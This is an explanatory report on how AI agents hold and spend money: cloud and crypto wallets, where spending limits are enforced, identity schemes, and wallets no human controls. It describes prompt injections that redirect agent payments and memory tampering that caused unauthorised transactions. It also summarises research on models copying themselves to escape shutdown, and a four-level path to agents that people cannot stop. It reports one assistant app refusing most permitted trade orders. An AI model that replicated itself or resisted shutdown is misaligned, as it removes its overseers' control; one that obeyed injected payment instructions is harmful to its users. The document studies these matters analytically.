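Amazon Web Services (AWS), a cloud computing provider, has a platform for running agents called Amazon Bedrock AgentCore. It previewed a payments feature for the platform in May 2026 and released it fully in August. The wallets come from Coinbase or from Privy, a wallet company owned by Stripe, rather than from AWS. A typical set-up involves both a developer and an end user, such as a travel company and its customer.

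1. The developer links AWS to an account with Coinbase or Privy. AWS stores the credentials where the agent can't see them.
2. The developer's code creates a wallet for the end user, whom it identifies by an email address.
3. The end user opens a link and funds the wallet with USDC, either bought by card or bank transfer or sent from another wallet.
4. The end user gives the agent permission to sign. At Coinbase, the permission lasts 7, 30, 60 or 90 days, with 30 as the default. At Privy, it lasts until the user revokes it.
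5. The developer opens a payment session with a budget and an expiry time. The example in AWS's *AgentCore payments quick start* is $5 for 60 minutes.
6. When the agent meets a paid service, AWS checks the price against what remains of the budget and, if it fits, asks the wallet provider to sign.

The payment fails without steps 3 and 4, as AWS's *Fund the wallet and grant agent permissions* explains. The end user can withdraw the permission at any time. Coinbase's model app for these wallets also includes a way to cash out, according to Coinbase's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*.

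AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore payments is now generally available* stresses the session budget, a fixed check outside the model that stops agents at the cap even if they mistake a response for permission to spend, or if they pay twice after a retry. The budget protects against the agent's mistakes, but it does much less to protect the end user against the developer, who sets it and can open a new session when the old one runs out. Someone who stole the developer's Coinbase credentials could presumably bypass AWS's budget by requesting signatures from Coinbase directly. The end user's own protection comes from the expiry of the permission and the amount they chose to deposit.

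In May, AWS added a section on these payments to its terms, which was recorded by ConductAtlas (2026), a site that tracks changes to companies' terms. Under this section, AWS is not in the flow of funds and has no custody or control of any wallet or key. Separate terms with the wallet provider cover the wallet, and the AWS customer is "solely responsible" for transactions, disputes and payment liability. That customer is the developer, and the person whose money the agent spends may have no contract with AWS.

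### A bare key

A developer can have the agent's own code generate a private key, save it in a file and sign transactions with it. This requires no wallet provider, so there are no provider terms to accept.

The article on Binance's site reports that many agent projects store keys on disk or in the agent's own code, and that thefts and accidental losses have followed. A thief can copy the file or trick the agent into revealing the key. Nobody can revoke a bare key, so an owner who discovers a theft can only try to move the remaining funds to a new address before the thief takes them.

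The human may keep a copy of the key, and most developers should, since deleting a server could otherwise destroy the only copy. Some projects instead seal the key so that even their own developers can't access it.

Decentralised finance lets people trade through smart contracts rather than through firms. Gong (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, expects it to be the first testing ground for agents that deal with one another, because they can trade there without first going through a financial firm's onboarding. In Gong's account, however, the legal principal is still a person or an institution, and the software acts on delegated authority.

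### Where a limit is enforced

Every provider advertises spending limits. Whether a limit holds depends on which computer checks it.

The weakest place to set a spending limit is in the agent itself. A developer can write "never spend more than $10 a day" into the agent's instructions or code, but the blockchain doesn't enforce it. The agent may misunderstand the rule or fall for a prompt injection, which is text planted in a web page or message that the model treats as an instruction. *Who Banks the Agents?* cites the security company Forcepoint, which found live injections designed to redirect agents' payments, including one for $5,000. The paper concludes that an agent's safety rails "cannot live anywhere the agent can reach". Its authors sell rails that sit outside the agent, so they have an interest in that conclusion, but Coinbase's own tests also support it. Given a clear order to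 trade, Claude's web app showed a preview and asked for confirmation, while ChatGPT placed the order at once. Claude's desktop app refused most of the orders that the web version placed. A user who relied on the assistant's caution would get a different level of protection from each app.

Providers therefore check limits on their own servers before signing. Coinbase's *CDP Wallet Policies* gives an example with two rules. The first accepts any payment of up to 1 ether, and the second accepts up to 2 ether if the recipient is on an allowlist. A payment of 1.5 ether to anyone not on the list matches neither rule, so Coinbase won't sign it, even if someone has persuaded the agent to request it. The user has to trust the provider to apply the rules correctly and to keep intruders out of its servers.

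A server can only check the requests that pass through it. On Ethereum-type networks, a wallet can grant another address an "allowance", a standing permission to take up to a certain number of tokens, and withdrawals under that allowance don't pass through the server. Trading contracts often need one. Suppose an agent grants a trading contract an allowance of 80 USDC in June, within Circle's default limit, and the user lowers the limit to 10 USDC in July. The contract can still take the 80 USDC, because it collects directly from the token contract without going through Circle. Circle counts each allowance in full against the limit when the agent grants it, and warns that its policies don't revoke existing allowances.

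The third place is a smart contract that holds the money, where the blockchain's nodes enforce the limit. Session keys are usually used with this kind of contract. A session key is a second key with narrower powers than the main one and often an expiry date. The owner keeps the main key and writes a rule into the contract, for example that the session key may send up to 10 USDC a day to five named sellers for the next 30 days. The agent gets only the session key. A thief who copied it could send at most 10 USDC a day, and only to those five sellers. The owner can cancel the session key without moving the funds.

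A contract can check a payment's amount and address but not which web page the agent is paying for, so it cannot enforce a list of approved sites. Klink's *Policies*, from a small wallet developer, therefore recommends combining a contract that enforces the basic caps with a server that adds the finer rules. If someone breaks into the server, the caps in the contract still limit the loss.

The word "session" means something different at each company. At Circle it is a 28-day login, and at AWS it is a budget that may last an hour. Privy's "session signers" work until the user revokes them. Under any of these arrangements, revoking access prevents new signatures but does not cancel an x402 authorisation that the agent has already signed.

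### The answers side by side

| Arrangement | Who can sign | Who can take the money out | Identity evidence needed to open it | Who counts as the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coinbase for Agents | Coinbase, on the order of the user or the agent | The user; the agent only through x402 payments of up to 5 USDC each | Full KYC, for the Coinbase account behind it | The account holder |
| Anchorage's Agentic Banking (beta) | Anchorage, within the client's rules | The client, through Anchorage | Verification of the person, team or business behind the agent | The client institution |
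| Coinbase Agentic Wallets | Coinbase's sealed hardware, on the order of whoever is logged in | The user, who can also export the key; the agent, within limits | An email address | The person or developer who signs up |
| Circle Agent Wallets | Circle's and the user's shares together, on the order of whoever is logged in | The user; the agent, within limits; anyone who can read the inbox | An email address | The person who logs in |
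| AgentCore payments | Coinbase or Privy, on the order of the end user or, with permission, the agent | The end user; the agent only by paying for services | An email address for the end user; AWS and wallet-provider accounts for the developer | The developer, in AWS's terms; the wallet has separate terms |
| Bare key | Any person or program with the key | The same | None | Nobody, as there are no terms |

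The entry for Agentic Wallets in the last column is based on the general terms for Coinbase's developer tools, which were written before the product existed (Coinbase, 2024). The terms cover anyone who uses the tools, whether for themselves or to build something for their own end users. The column shows only who agreed to the contract, which doesn't prove who owns the tokens. However, according to an automated analysis by ConductAtlas, Coinbase's 2026 user agreement treats assets in an exchange account as the customer's.

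### "The agent's own wallet"

The account an agent uses in Coinbase for Agents belongs to the user under all three meanings of holding money. Coinbase controls the keys, the user is the customer of record, and nothing in the arrangement transfers title to the software. Coinbase writes that the product gives an agent "its own financial account", which the same sentence defines as "an isolated portfolio inside your Coinbase account". "Own" means only that the balance is separate, and the user can choose not to separate it. The press repeated the first half of Coinbase's sentence. The Defiant ran the headline *Coinbase Gives AI Agents Their Own Accounts to Trade and Pay*, and SiliconANGLE's *Coinbase for Agents lets AI assistants trade crypto and move money* (2026) called the product "a separate account built for agents" just before explaining that users connect an existing account.

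A company expense card would be a closer comparison than Coinbase's gift card comparison at the launch or McCauley's allowance. Gift cards and allowances belong to the people who receive them. An employee can spend with an expense card up to a limit, but the company can cancel it and the money was never the employee's.

The phrase is more accurate for Agentic Wallets and Circle's Agent Wallets. The agent has a separate address and can send money from it without asking, which is most of what key control means in practice. But it shares that control with the user, and it depends on a provider that can refuse to sign. Coinbase doesn't always present separateness as an advantage. When it launched a tool in May 2026 that lets agents work through a user's existing wallet on its Base network, it contrasted the tool with "siloed agentic wallets that only live in a terminal" (Roberts, 2026, *Coinbase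 pushes further into AI payments with new MCP for Base network*).

An agent can have sole control of a wallet only if it holds the private key directly and no human has kept a copy. Even then, it gains no legal title to the money.

The makers of email-only wallets probably didn't intend it, but an agent with its own inbox could open a Circle wallet, accept the terms by script and take payment in USDC from other agents. Circle would screen the wallet's transfers against sanctions lists, but that doesn't reveal who is behind an address, and the company's only record of the customer would be an email address that no human reads.

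## Ways to tie a paying agent to a verified person or company

A seller who finds only an unread email address behind a wallet has nobody to send a bill to. Several companies and standards groups now offer stronger evidence of who is behind an agent. They tend to call the result "verified", which can mean any of four things:

1. A unique human exists behind the agent, but the seller doesn't learn who. World's AgentKit proves this.
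2. A named person or company is behind the agent. "Know your agent" credentials, such as Skyfire's, attest to this.
3. The user authorised this purchase. Google's AP2 and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent provide signed evidence of it.
4. The agent's software has a stable identifier, so others can recognise it next time. The ERC-8004 registries supply one.

Proof of a person's identity, an agent's identity, or approval for a purchase does little to establish the other two. For example, a verified person may never have approved the purchase, and an agent with a well-known identifier may have an owner nobody can find.

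### A unique human: World's AgentKit

World, the identity company that Sam Altman co-founded, released a beta of AgentKit in March 2026. AgentKit lets a website count the humans behind agents, to deal with people who run many agents and pass them off as many different people. Biometric Update's *AI agents inspire Skynet comparisons with fresh skins, more responsibility* reported World's example of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where a few people used large numbers of agents to promote certain tokens and distort engagement figures.

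1. **Scan.** A person looks into an Orb, a device that scans the iris and turns the image into an encrypted code. The person then has a World ID, a credential in a phone app.
2. **Delegation.** The person registers the agent's wallet address. The app supplies a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here the statement is that the person holds a valid World ID. AgentBook, a smart contract on World's own blockchain, records the address beside an anonymous number that stands for the human.
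3. **Challenge.** When the agent requests a paid page, the site's 402 reply contains the price and a short text to sign. The text expires after five minutes by default.
4. **Signature.** The agent's software signs the text with the wallet's private key and sends it back.
5. **Lookup.** The site checks the signature and finds the human's number in AgentBook.
6. **Count.** The site checks how much that human has already used, then grants free access, offers a discount or asks for the full price.

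The agent can present its proof instead of an x402 payment or with a reduced one. Worldcoin's *Using AgentKit as an Agent* shows that each wallet needs to be registered only once. After that, the agent presents an ordinary signature, not a new zero-knowledge proof.

Exa, a search service for AI agents, gives each verified human 100 free requests a month. Exa's *What is AgentKit?* explains that all of a person's agents share this allowance, so creating fifty agents doesn't bring any more free requests. Unchained's *World expands AgentKit* reports that World tested the same idea by offering 500 hats for agents to order, one per human regardless of how many agents they had, and that buyers in four countries claimed them all.

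The site never learns the person's name. An executive at Tools for Humanity, the company behind World, compared the delegation to a power of attorney, according to The Paypers' *Tools for Humanity launches AgentKit for AI agents*. But AgentKit's signature doesn't name the person who grants it or describe what the agent may do, as a power of attorney would. A cheated seller can block the person's number, and with it all of that person's registered agents. This is better than blocking a wallet address, but a court can't summon someone identified only by an anonymous number.

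All of a person's registered wallets share one number in AgentBook, so anyone who can look up addresses there could presumably work out which wallets belong to the same person. An exchange that had funded any one of those wallets might then be able to name that person.

### A named person or company: know-your-agent credentials

"Know your agent" is modeled on "know your customer". PYMNTS's *Agentic Commerce Pushes ‘Know Your Human’ Into Verification Processes* explains it as confirming that an agent acts for a particular customer or business. One credential for this is the KYAPay token from Skyfire, a payments company for agents. Agarwal and Jones (2026) specify it in *KYAPay Token*, whose latest draft is dated 16 November 2026 and has no formal standing at the IETF.

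An issuer such as Skyfire checks the identity of a person or company (the principal). It then signs a token, a short block of data that describes the principal, the platform that runs the agent, and the agent itself. The agent attaches the token to its request, and the seller checks the issuer's signature without contacting the issuer each time. The seller still has to decide which issuers to trust.

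By default the token identifies the principal by an arbitrary code instead of a name. The code is different for every seller, so two sellers cannot use it to find out that they share a customer. A seller may require a name, an email address or company details if the transaction needs them and the principal has agreed to disclose them. The issuer keeps records linking each token to the identity check. Agarwal and Jones leave the applicable law to determine how long the issuer keeps these records and when it must give them to a court. A cheated seller can therefore ask the issuer for the principal's name, which isn't possible with AgentKit.

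Skyfire's *Know Your Agent (KYA)* describes verification as optional. Verification requires a subscription, and one check covers all the agents a customer controls. If a seller requires a level of verification the buyer doesn't have, Skyfire's system doesn't create the token, so the sale stops.

### Permission for a purchase: AP2 and Verifiable Intent

A shop may care less about the customer's name than about whether the customer will later deny placing the order. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) deals with this through mandates, which are signed statements of what an agent may buy. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines two. The Checkout Mandate shows the merchant that the agent may buy a given basket of goods, and the Payment Mandate shows the payment firms that it may pay for that basket. Older descriptions, such as AP2's overview, use the names Intent Mandate and Cart Mandate.

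Both mandates contain a hash, or digital fingerprint, of the basket the merchant signed, so nobody can use them for a different basket. The signature in x402's basic payment, by contrast, doesn't cover the item bought.

AP2 treats the shopping agent as a potential attacker, so the user approves the purchase on a "trusted surface", a screen run by fixed code rather than a language model. If the user is present, they sign the final basket. Otherwise, they sign a set of limits in advance, together with the agent's public key, and the agent later signs the final basket with its own key. The merchant must check the Checkout Mandate before completing the sale, and the firm that stores the user's payment details must check the Payment Mandate before releasing them. If either check fails, the agent gets an error message and the purchase does not go through.

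Verifiable Intent, which Mastercard developed with Google and announced in March 2026, follows the same pattern. Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent* promises consumers, merchants and card issuers a tamper-resistant record of what the user authorised. The draft specification, Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent (VI)* (2026), gives the example of a user who wants a racket and some balls for under $300 from Tennis Warehouse.

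A credential provider, such as the user's bank, has already signed a credential that ties an email address and the last four digits of a card to a key on the user's device. The credential lasts about a year. The user signs a permission with that key, covering the $300 limit, the merchant's name and the agent's public key. The permission lasts between 24 hours and 30 days. Once the agent has chosen the goods, it signs one message for the payment network and another for the merchant, and both expire after about five minutes. Anyone checking the purchase can trace the signatures from the agent to the device and then to the card.

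The network can automatically check the amount, payee and merchant. Brand, colour and size are included only for information, so an agent that buys the wrong racket for $290 may still produce a valid set of signatures.

How well a mandate identifies the user depends on the first credential, and Mastercard leaves the enrolment of credential providers out of the specification. AP2 lets merchants rely on a list of trusted agent providers instead of the user's own credential, in which case the provider vouches for the user. AP2 works with any payment instrument, and if someone pays from a self-hosted wallet, the mandate might show only that the holder of some key approved the purchase.

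Google and Mastercard have since given the two specifications to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body known for its login standards, according to DesignRush's *Google, Mastercard Hand AI Payment Standards to FIDO Alliance*.

### A stable identifier: ERC-8004

Ethereum's *ERC-8004* is a proposed standard for public registries of agents. Its contracts have been live on Ethereum since January 2026. One registry lists agents, another collects feedback about them, and a third records independent checks of their work.

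Registering an agent creates a unique token that points to a file with the agent's name, description and web addresses, and sometimes its wallets. Base's *Agent registration* directs developers to a web page where they can do this without writing code. Nobody checks the owner's identity. The registry treats whoever holds the token as the agent's owner, and the holder can transfer the token like any other collectible token. CryptoSlate explains that changing the payment address in an entry requires a further signature, so an attacker can't easily divert payments meant for an agent with a good reputation.

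The number of agents using the standard grew from 337 at the start of 2026 to nearly 130,000 in March, according to The Defiant's *World Launches AgentKit to Let AI Agents Carry Proof of Human Backing*. However, Gong cites research by Xiong and colleagues, who found that many registrations are placeholders rather than working agents.

The feedback is also weak evidence. *AgentValve* (2026), a paper on payment authorisation, cites a study of three blockchains on which more than 98% of feedback records had neither a declared proof of payment nor a link to a task. On each blockchain, a single top rating was enough to lift the median rated agent above a trust threshold of 90. Posting a rating on Ethereum typically cost about 5.5 cents.

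ERC-8004's designers acknowledge that an agent's reputation can be inflated by a Sybil attack, in which one operator appears under many names. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) concludes that no current standard guarantees that agents can be counted as distinct entities, because anyone can copy an agent at almost no cost. World avoids this problem by counting humans instead, using their irises to tell them apart because irises are harder to copy than agents.

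| Scheme | Who issues it | Signed data | Who checks | If it is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentKit | World, after an iris scan | The site's challenge, with the wallet's key | The site, using AgentBook | The agent pays the normal price or gets a standard service |
| KYAPay | Skyfire or another issuer, after an identity check | A description of the principal, platform and agent, with the issuer's key | The seller or its security service | No effect unless the seller requires it; then the sale stops |
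| AP2 and Verifiable Intent | The user; in Verifiable Intent, on the basis of a credential from a provider | The basket, or limits on it, with the user's key; for advance permissions, also the final basket with the agent's key | The merchant and payment firms | Under AP2, the merchant must not complete the sale |
| ERC-8004 | The owner, by registering | The registration, with the owner's key | Anyone who reads the registry | The payment goes through as usual |

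### How the links fail

Sellers can ignore all of these schemes, since the basic x402 payment requires none of them. A seller who demands one turns away paying customers. At Exa, an unregistered agent can still pay. Browserbase, which runs web browsers in the cloud for agents, gives agents with a valid AgentKit proof a browser that bot filters recognise. Browserbase's *AgentKit by Tools for Humanity* states that the company never rejects a paid request for lack of proof, and that an agent without one gets a standard browser. AP2's strict rules bind only merchants who adopt it.

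Free requests and discounts give agents a reason to register anyway. Companies that filter web traffic for other sites could also push agents to register. *Using KYAPay Tokens* (Agarwal, Jones and Thumma, 2026) describes how these companies can check the tokens, and Thumma works for Akamai, one of the largest. If the main filtering companies began to block agents without a token, verification could become nearly compulsory without any new law.

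People can also lend or sell their credentials. Someone with a genuine World ID could register wallets for fifty strangers for a fee. Exa limits each verified person to 100 free requests a month, so the fifty would have to share them. If a search costs a cent, those requests are worth about a dollar, which leaves little to sell. But AgentKit has a mode in which human-backed agents always get free access, and a site that used it without a limit per person would give all fifty unlimited free requests.

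By default, anyone who obtains a KYAPay token can use it, including a thief. Agarwal and Jones advise issuers to keep tokens short-lived, and the token in their example expires after five minutes. They also recommend tying each token to a key that the agent holds, so a copied token is useless without the key. x402's delegation grants, which let one agent spend on another's authority, have a similar gap. According to Vauban Research's *x402 Delegation Binding for Agentic HTTP Pipelines* (2026), these grants limit spending and set an expiry date but don't specify which agent may use them.

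Expiry does not stop a thief who has copied the wallet's private key, because the thief can sign a fresh challenge each time. The owner then has to revoke the credential, and the seller has to check for revocation. IETF's *SD-JWT VC*, a September 2025 draft related to the format of AP2's mandates, makes that check optional.

An agent's link to a verified person or company may stop showing who directs it, even when nothing has been stolen. If a company passes an identity check in January and sells the agent and its keys in March, the agent's signatures remain valid. If the agent is in an ERC-8004 registry, the ledger records a transfer of its token but not a private handover of its keys, and the new owner gets the old reputation either way. A prompt injection can also put a stranger in control of an agent for a few minutes while its credentials remain genuine.

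Gong argues that an agent's identity should combine its operator, web address, software version, spending authority, permitted tasks and past behaviour. KYAPay partly does this by requiring the issuer to assign a new identifier when the principal, platform or agent changes. Its token can also show when the human last logged in, so a merchant could require a login within the past hour. But if a company sells its agent to a new owner, the issuer has to learn of the sale before it can assign a new identifier, and a company that sells quietly has no reason to report it.

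Narrow permissions are a better defence here because they limit the loss no matter who is directing the agent. A stranger who hijacked the agent in Mastercard's example could spend at most $300, and only at Tennis Warehouse. AP2 forbids the shopping agent to use one advance permission for several baskets, but this rule is weak because it depends on compliance by the agent, which AP2 treats as a potential attacker. If the agent broke the rule, the payment firm would have to notice the second basket.

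### Should registration be compulsory?

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes an "Autonomy Under Law Architecture" in which a registry ties every AI system to one or more identified legal persons. An agent with no identifiable owner could not be registered unless the law made the agent itself a legal person. People with something to hide won't join a voluntary scheme, but registration here would be a condition of taking part in the economy, and organisations would admit only registered agents. Each agent would be subject to machine-readable legal terms that software checks as the agent acts, and withdrawing its authority would work as a "legal kill switch".

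Blycha and colleagues argue that existing protocols can show that an agent exists and had technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether that permission was legally valid. This is a fair criticism of AgentKit and ERC-8004, but less so of KYAPay, whose issuer knows the principal. Blycha and colleagues add that courts work slowly and after the fact, and may be unable to trace the responsible person. If legislators made deployers liable for their agents even without fault, deployers would need a way to measure and insure that risk. They also warn that unregistered agents able to copy themselves could destabilise the economy.

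The argument is strongest for agents in the fourth grade, which have no identifiable owner, because none of the voluntary schemes reaches them. But the proposal is untested, and the paper lists empirical validation among its open questions. A registry also couldn't stop an unregistered program from creating a key and sending USDC to another program, so a legal duty would have to fall on sellers, wallet providers or facilitators. This might work fairly well for x402 at first, since a few facilitators handle most transactions, but anyone can set up a new one.

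World has already faced the privacy objection. The Defiant reports that authorities in Kenya, Spain, Portugal, Hong Kong and South Korea have investigated or suspended its collection of biometric data, and that Kenya's High Court ruled the collection there illegal. Critics argue that a global identity system built on iris scans creates risks that cryptography alone cannot remove. Such a system can also spread beyond its first use. Singal (2026) reported in *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* that World was offering its proof of human to banks by October 2026.

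A registry of agents wouldn't need iris scans, but it could make an agent's purchases traceable to a person. An agent that buys searches, articles and medical information leaves a detailed record of what its principal wants to know. World says websites need to confirm only that a unique human is behind an agent, not who that person is.

Compulsory registration would also exclude people. A student with a few dollars in USDC can now run an agent that buys data for a few cents at a time without opening an account anywhere. World had verified nearly 18 million people by March, or roughly one in 450 worldwide, and Skyfire charges for verification. Whoever ran a compulsory registry could also refuse applicants or remove them. ERC-8004's designers want identifiers that nobody can censor, and *Toward Web 4.0* treats dependence on a single registrar as part of the problem to solve.

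*AgentValve* offers a way to limit harm without identifying anyone. Agents in a network set limits on how much they trust one another. If honest agents have extended $20 of trust to a group of accounts, the group's operator can draw on no more than $20, even after adding a thousand fake accounts. This protects sellers from large numbers of fake accounts, but a victim who loses the $20 still doesn't know whom to sue.

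A compulsory registry would answer much of the privacy objection if it divided knowledge the way KYAPay does. Sellers would see a code, and a court could order the issuer to reveal the name behind it. But the issuer's records would be worth stealing, and people who couldn't pass the identity check would still be excluded. The registry would also have no name for an agent that never registered.

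## Wallets that no human controls

Even an unregistered agent usually has somebody behind it who can empty its wallet. A few developers have tried to remove that person's control so that only the software can spend. Xu (2026) gives a reason for this in *The Agent Economy*, arguing that agents will remain tools as long as they depend, as they do today, on a human who holds the legal identity, the bank account or the keys.

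Software can have sole power to sign payments, at least for a while. But it needs a machine to run on, code to follow and usually an AI model to decide what to buy, and people can interfere with all of these.

### A key that nobody can copy

One design runs the agent's program in a trusted execution environment, the kind of sealed hardware Coinbase uses to hold the keys to its Agentic Wallets. Coinbase lets the user export the key, but nobody can export it in this design, because the program creates the private key inside the sealed part of the processor, signs payments there, and contains no instruction that would release the key.

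Outsiders can check this to some extent. The processor issues an attestation, a signed certificate that contains a hash of the running program. Anyone with the source code can compute its hash and compare the two. Xu expects the certificate to show that the code is the expected code, that the hardware is genuine, and that secrets such as private keys have not leaked. But it can show that the keys have not leaked only if somebody has read the code and found no way for them to get out. Allen and colleagues point out that an agent with secret code can prove that something ran correctly, but not that it deserves trust. They suggest that a language model inside the sealed hardware could audit the secret code and publish only its verdict. It is an open question how well this would work against code written to fool the model.

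An agent called tee_hee_he used this design. According to *Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026), its credentials for X and an Ethereum wallet were created inside sealed Intel hardware and stayed there, so no developer could act as the agent during the run. The design also included a timed release for recovering the credentials, so the software had sole control of the keys only until the timer ran out.

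An operator who can't access the agent's key can still stop the agent from spending by switching off the machine, but can't take the money. It stays at its address, permanently if the machine never restarts and no copy of the key exists.

The operator may also be able to restart the machine from an older saved state, which Allen and colleagues call a rollback attack. This doesn't reverse payments already recorded on the blockchain. If the agent pays a supplier at noon and the operator then restores its memory from eleven o'clock, the agent has no record of the payment and may pay again unless it checks the ledger. The operator could also start the machine twice from the same saved state and supply different information each time, creating two inconsistent versions of the agent's memory. Several machines can defend against these attacks by jointly tracking the latest state, but Allen and colleagues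 cite research showing that attempts to use a blockchain for this are often flawed.

Changing the code is harder, because a changed program has a different hash and the hardware can withhold the old program's secrets from it. But a developer who rules out all updates can't fix mistakes. If the program accepts updates, whoever approves them can approve one that reveals the key.

The AI model is often easier to interfere with than the key. Large models usually run on a company's servers, and the program in the sealed hardware queries them to decide what to do next. The company can close the account, and anyone who can alter the model's answers can steer payments without the key. An agent could avoid depending on that company by running an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download, on a rented machine, but it would then depend on the firm that rents out the machine.

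Strangers can also manipulate the agent. Allen and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers made small changes to the stored memory of an agent built with ElizaOS, a toolkit for crypto agents, and induced it to make unauthorised transactions. Sealed hardware can prevent the machine's operator from editing that memory, but it can't detect whether a web page the agent reads was planted to mislead it.

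The hardware may also fail. Its guarantees hold only if the manufacturer built the chip as promised and kept no copy of its secret key, and if no attacker has found a way to break into it. An attacker who broke in could copy the wallet's key and spend the money.

### A contract that only the agent can direct

The other design puts the money in a smart contract that has no rule allowing a human to withdraw it. The contract pays only when the agent orders it to. AI models need too much storage and computing power to run well on a blockchain, so the agent runs elsewhere and sends signed orders. The contract accepts orders signed with the agent's key, so a developer who has a copy of the key can give the same orders. If the key exists only in sealed hardware, the machine's operator can still stop the orders from reaching the contract.

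Like session key limits, the contract's limits bind both the agent and anyone who hijacks it. But a mistake in the rules is hard to undo, and if the agent's key is lost, the money can't be accessed. An emergency exit would solve both problems by giving final control back to whoever can use it. Circle can still freeze any USDC in the contract.

A contract can also work without an AI model. *Self-Replicating and Self-Employed Smart Contract on Ethereum Blockchain* (Masumori, Maruyama and Ikegami, 2024) describes a contract that copies itself. The researchers wanted to create artificial agents that live for themselves and are not tools for humans. They tested the contract in 2022 on a test network, where the tokens have no market value. Such a contract is harder to stop than an AI agent because it has no model to withdraw, but it can do only what its rules allow.

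### Automation and two kinds of autonomy

Allen and colleagues count among the field's misconceptions the idea that a wallet makes an agent autonomous. Companies that sell wallets for agents often make this claim, arguing that an agent with a wallet can earn, spend and "survive" on its own. Allen and colleagues attribute part of the confusion to the word "autonomous", which AI researchers and blockchain developers use differently.

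Intelligence autonomy is the ability to act on one's own perception, learning and experience instead of strictly following programmed rules. Modern AI agents have a lot of it. Execution autonomy is resistance to tampering, censorship and shutdown. Smart contracts are highly resistant to these, but an agent on an ordinary server has very little resistance because an administrator can turn the server off.

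A wallet doesn't make the model more capable or the server harder to turn off. Allen and colleagues conclude that it automates the agent's trades and payments, so a human doesn't have to approve each step, but leaves the agent under its operator's control. This automation doesn't require a blockchain, as Meow's bank accounts show. Blockchains do offer neutrality, because the nodes process a program's payment like anyone else's.

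This is right about the wallets on sale today. The sealed designs go further, but their execution autonomy comes from the hardware and the contract. It is also partial, since somebody may still be able to unplug the machine the agent runs on, even if nobody can take its money. In their work on "sovereign agents", summarised in *Conversable Complexity* (2026), Hu and Rong argue that autonomy depends on infrastructure as well as on what the model can do.

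Allen and colleagues take seriously the possibility of agents that nobody can shut down. Someone might deploy one on purpose, or an ordinary agent might escape and copy itself. They cite Pan and colleagues, who found that existing models could create a running copy of themselves on the same machine. Black and colleagues found that models could do many of the steps needed to spread to outside servers, such as renting one, but not the whole process, and that they had particular trouble with identity verification. Models have improved quickly, so these limits may not last, but better programming skills don't weaken identity checks.

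### The case for self-sovereign agents

Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, argue that agents independent of any human are a near-term possibility. They define a self-sovereign agent as a long-lived AI system that obtains and spends whatever it needs to keep itself running, and that makes its own plans and carries them out online with no continuing help from people. They describe four levels on the way there:

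| Level | What the agent can do | How people can still stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool-assisted | Carry out long tasks with accounts and computing power that a sponsor provides | End the program or revoke its credentials |
| 2. Economically self-sustained | Hold and spend money, and earn enough to cover its costs | Shut down its server or account, whatever its balance |
| 3. Replication-persistent | Rent new machines and start copies of itself there | Shut down copies faster than new ones start |
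| 4. Fully self-sovereign | Also change its own strategies, tools and code when conditions change | No single company or authority can do it alone |

Qu and colleagues agree with Allen and colleagues that, at the second level, money alone doesn't protect an agent from its host. They differ over how close the last two levels are. Qu and colleagues point out that the parts already exist: wallets without identity checks, AI services and servers that accept cryptocurrency, and agents that write and deploy code. But parts that work separately may not work together for months without help. Qu and colleagues list obstacles, including small errors that build up over long tasks and changes the agent makes that break something that used to work. They also acknowledge that no fully self-sovereign agent exists.

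Qu and colleagues give two reasons a developer might build an agent that the developer can't control. An agent that depends less on any one platform is harder to suspend and may earn more in the long run, and some people will release one as an experiment. Their discussion of wallets weakens the first reason. They compare agents whose copies keep all their earnings, share a wallet with the developer, or pay the developer a kind of tax, and they expect the arrangements that pay the developer to appear first. With a shared wallet, the developer can withdraw the funds and so keeps key control.

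Qu and colleagues consider the objection that cloud companies and governments will prevent such agents. They reply that central control affects how common the agents are, not whether they exist. This is a large concession, since a handful of agents earning small sums would be only a curiosity. They respond with the example of botnets, networks of hijacked computers that seemed marginal at first and went on to do lasting damage.

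### Whether an agent can pay its own bills

An agent reaches the second level when its expected revenue at least covers its operating cost over some period, such as a week. Qu and colleagues write this as

E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

where E[R] is the expected revenue. The costs are, in order, running the AI model, outside tools, servers and storage, transaction fees, and failed attempts.

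Two figures they cite give a rough idea of the sums involved. The maker of one AI model reports a running cost of about $1 an hour, or $168 a week. A developer reported on LinkedIn that an agent had published over 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. Suppose one agent had that running cost and those earnings, and also spent $10 on tools, $15 on a server, $2 on transaction fees and $10 on failed attempts. It would spend $205 and lose $5 that week. If the model cost 90 cents an hour instead, the agent would make almost $12.

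An agent that breaks even on average may still run out of money. Suppose it averaged the same $200 a week, but with a 25% chance each week of earning $800 and a 75% chance of earning nothing. If it started with a reserve for four weeks of costs, it would have a 32% chance (0.75^4) of earning nothing in those weeks. It could not then pay for its server, even though its business covered its costs on average. A company in that position can often borrow, but an agent without an owner would need a larger reserve.

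The best evidence Qu and colleagues had on agents' earning power was a discouraging score of 2.5% for a leading agent on the Remote Labor Index. The index measures how often agents complete real freelance projects, in fields such as architecture and game development, at least as well as a professional. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reports a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

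If a client pays $200 for acceptable work and nothing otherwise, an attempt earns an average of $5 at the old score and almost $83 at the new one, so the agent can spend more than 16 times as much per attempt and still break even. Low success rates are no longer a good reason to think that agents can't support themselves by freelancing.

The score doesn't show that any agent earns its own living. The index doesn't subtract the cost of the work, and Claude scored 41.3% at a high effort setting, which uses more computing. The agents in the test are also given their projects, while a freelancer has to find clients, open an account on a platform and get paid. Anthropic doesn't publish Claude's weights, the numbers that make up the model, so an agent that earns its living with Claude could lose its income if its access ended.

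### Truth Terminal, Freysa and Spore.fun

Truth Terminal, a chatbot with an account on X, is the agent that people most often cite as having its own money. Andy Ayrey, a researcher in New Zealand, created it in 2024 as an art project. The investor Marc Andreessen gave it $50,000 in bitcoin that July. The bot then promoted a made-up religion based on an old internet meme, and an anonymous developer created a token called GOAT in its honour (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2024, *Truth Terminal*). People sent GOAT and other tokens to the bot's address, and when their prices rose, the press called the bot the first AI millionaire.

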